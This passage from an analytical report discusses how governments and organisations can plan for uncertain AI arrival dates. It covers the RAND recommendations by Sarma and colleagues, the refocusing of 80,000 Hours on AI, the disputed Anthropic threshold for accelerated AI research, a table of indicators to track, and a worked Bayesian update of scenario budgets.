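Sarma and colleagues also give the case against. A large enough L makes p × L exceed any cost, so anyone can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a catastrophe. The remedy is to count only the loss that the measure would prevent. A reporting rule that lowers the chance of a disaster by one part in a thousand should get credit for a thousandth of the loss. It is also easy to underestimate the costs of badly designed rules, which favour big companies that can afford lawyers, block defensive uses of AI and discourage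 research that nobody will ever know was possible.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that would be useful on any timeline. For a government, these include technical staff, the ability to test AI systems, a way to track trends, and forums for working with other countries. Support for research, infrastructure and training should also continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting programmes is expensive. Other policies depend on assumptions about timing. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming early arrival, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming a late or gradual one. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly, so that it is clear which policies to revisit when the evidence changes.

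For security, they advise assuming the earlier of the plausible dates and testing models before release. Economic measures can wait for visible effects on jobs and wages, but governments have to start building the systems that deliver them before then. Money for unemployment insurance, places on training courses and benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration. A government that begins this work only when layoffs start will be late in scenario 2. In scenario 1 even a good retraining system might fail, because there may be no comparable new jobs to train people for.

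The review proposes rethinking plans that assume a late arrival if AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Its chapter on strategy warns against tying a fixed response to such signs. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and none of these events alone changed policy dramatically. The two pieces of advice are compatible if crossing a threshold obliges an organisation to reconsider its plans by a set date but leaves the outcome open. Without that obligation, a busy ministry could easily note each milestone and do nothing.

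Language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of the RAND text, and people directed, checked and revised it. The reasoning above doesn't depend on who wrote it, but the text's summaries of other people's work need more care. For example, it describes HLMI loosely, though it isn't known whether a model or a person introduced that description.

### How 80,000 Hours changed direction

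In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours decided to focus its active effort on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016 but had also kept producing advice on many others. It said it was narrowing its focus because AGI by 2030 had become plausible, there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms settled, and the charity was well placed to help more people do so.

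The charity gave up most new research on careers unrelated to AI and much of its work on building the wider effective altruism community. It also became more selective about listing jobs outside AI on its website. But it left its old articles online and went ahead with a general career guide, and it pointed out that other groups already gave advice on animal welfare and other causes. The charity described the change as a bet that might not succeed. Keeping the old articles online was a hedge that took few resources, though they will gradually become less useful if nobody updates them.

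One reader was convinced that the new direction was valuable but wanted it to have a separate name. She argued that a new charity would find it very hard to rebuild thirteen years of trust and search rankings, and that people who weren't yet persuaded about AI would lose a good place to start. She also argued that early AGI makes other work more urgent. If AGI is five years away, experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe the forecasts.

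A member of staff replied that the real question was how to use the existing staff and website, which didn't reflect how urgent they thought AI was. Work on nuclear and biological risks could still qualify, because the test was how much the work helped AI go better, not how closely it related to AI.

Under the budget rule, a specialised charity can be a sensible part of a varied field even if it bets everything on one range of dates, as long as the field as a whole still has the right mix. This charity admitted that other areas would become more neglected. Its case didn't depend entirely on AI arriving early, since it had ranked AI first for nine years. Its plan for changing course was weaker. The charity promised to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong and to revisit its goals after 2025, but its announcement named no measurable signs.

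### A disputed threshold at Anthropic

Naming a measurable sign doesn't prevent arguments either. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes its two conditions: overall capabilities must be improving, or expected to improve, twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that AI's work is the cause. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had already crossed it.

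METR also had doubts about the timing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The views differ by about four months, which is long enough for AI's time horizon on software tasks to double.

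The threshold of 2 lies well inside METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, so the evidence does not settle whether it has been met. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier one, so a slow baseline would make the speedup look too large. METR's figure covers well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending seems to explain much of the acceleration.

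Asking the company's staff wouldn't settle it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people are poor at answering such questions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy. The company would then be judging whether its own threshold applies while preparing to sell shares.

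An organisation that sets a threshold should therefore write down the exact measure, the baseline, who decides, and how sure they have to be. The rule for preparation gives the required level of confidence. If acting late would be five times as bad as acting unnecessarily early, the organisation should act once it thinks the chance that the threshold has been crossed is above about one in six (1 ÷ (1 + 5)).

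### Signs to review

Organisations should track separate signs for TAI and strong AGI, because AI can advance quickly towards the first while hardly moving towards the second. A longer time horizon on METR's software tasks suggests that TAI with limited generality is getting closer. Success at messy work is better evidence of progress towards strong AGI.

Two newer measures help fill the gap between them. The first is METR's "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, which is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300, so people still achieved more with budgets above a few thousand dollars. METR hadn't yet tested the newest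 models. The second measure is the 80% horizon on real tasks inside AI companies, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts at nine minutes for Google and about 16 for OpenAI.

Revenue is a rough sign of adoption. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. From $100 billion a year in July 2026, it would reach $1 trillion around August 2027 at the 2026 rate, or in mid-2028 at the 2024 rate.

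The table's thresholds for time horizons and automated research follow Sarma and colleagues. The others are illustrative, and each organisation should set its own before the next results come out.

| Sign | Which arrival it mainly concerns | Latest value | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on METR's software tasks, 50% success | Limited AI | About 40 hours | 160 hours (four working weeks) | Review every plan that assumes TAI after 2030 |
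| Share of AI research automated | Limited AI, then strong AGI | AI mostly assists people (Infobae) | More than half | Move uncommitted money from scenarios 3 and 4 to 1 and 2 |
| Expenditure horizon | Limited AI, then strong AGI | $0–3,300, older models (The Decoder) | $100,000 | Get an outside estimate of how soon strong AGI could follow |
| Length of real tasks inside AI companies, 80% success | Both | 9–16 minutes | Eight hours | Stop starting projects that need five years, unless they keep their value after strong AGI |
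| Freelance projects that AI does as well as a professional | Strong AGI | 15.8% | 50% | Test emergency plans for strong AGI |
| Businesses in which AI makes all the decisions | Strong AGI | Andon's café and shop losing money | Several profitable for a year | Put those plans into effect |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Adoption of limited AI | $100 billion (July) | $1 trillion | Open retraining places and prepare income support |
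| American economic growth after inflation | Transformation | No clear effect, forecasts of about 2% | 4% for two years, outside a recovery | Expand income support and revise tax plans |

The rows are more informative together than separately. If software horizons and revenue pass their thresholds while the freelance projects and AI-run businesses lag, the world is probably in scenario 2. If the messy-work signs also rise quickly, scenario 1 becomes much more likely. Growth will probably respond last, so a finance ministry that watches only growth will get almost no warning.

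Some thresholds carry little information because AI will cross them in nearly every scenario. If the software horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 160 hours by about April 2027. That date is still useful for a review, but crossing the threshold won't do much to distinguish scenario 1 from scenario 2. Single readings can also be misleading. Lee reports that one of METR's own researchers called its measurement "extremely noisy". Expensive actions should therefore require two signs from different sources. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, both will give false alarms only 1% of the time. Two figures from the same company's data offer much less protection.

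Sarma and colleagues think annual reviews would be too slow if powerful AI arrives in the late 2020s. At the current pace, AI's time horizon would grow tenfold between annual reviews, but less than twofold between quarterly ones.

### Updating the budget after new evidence

When a sign changes, an organisation can use Bayes' rule to update the probability of each scenario. The organisation multiplies each scenario's previous probability by the chance of seeing that change if the scenario is true, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

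For example, the illustrative probabilities rest partly on forecasts from March 2026, so they don't account for METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress has about doubled, mostly because of AI. Suppose a foundation thinks the chance of such a finding by now was 60% in scenario 1, 40% in scenario 2, 20% in scenario 3 and 10% in scenario 4. These figures are invented, but their order is reasonable because early arrival probably requires AI to speed up research soon.

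For scenario 1, the product is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. The four products add up to 0.32, so scenario 1's new probability is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or 37.5%.

That treats the finding as certain, although Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence and economists dispute the cause. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that the finding is uninformative, in which case it would keep its old probabilities. The probability of scenario 1 is then 0.7 × 37.5% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 32%. The last column applies the budget rule again, with more leverage in the early scenarios.

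| Scenario | Before | Chance of the finding | After, if reliable | After allowing for doubt | New budget share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 37.5% | 32% | 38% |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 37.5% | 35% | 41% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 19% | 22% | 17% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 10% | 4% |

The size of the change depends on what the foundation already expected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi updated only slightly because he had already moved his dates earlier. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the same finding surprised him much more. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times. A foundation that had already adjusted for that figure should adjust only for the difference, or it will count much of the same evidence twice.

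Scenario 1's share of the budget rises from 26% to 38%, but the foundation needn't cancel its existing grants. If the new shares are right, keeping the old ones wastes only about 5% of the budget. On a $10 million budget that is roughly $500,000, so a reorganisation that costs more would do more harm than good. Redirecting uncommitted money costs almost nothing.
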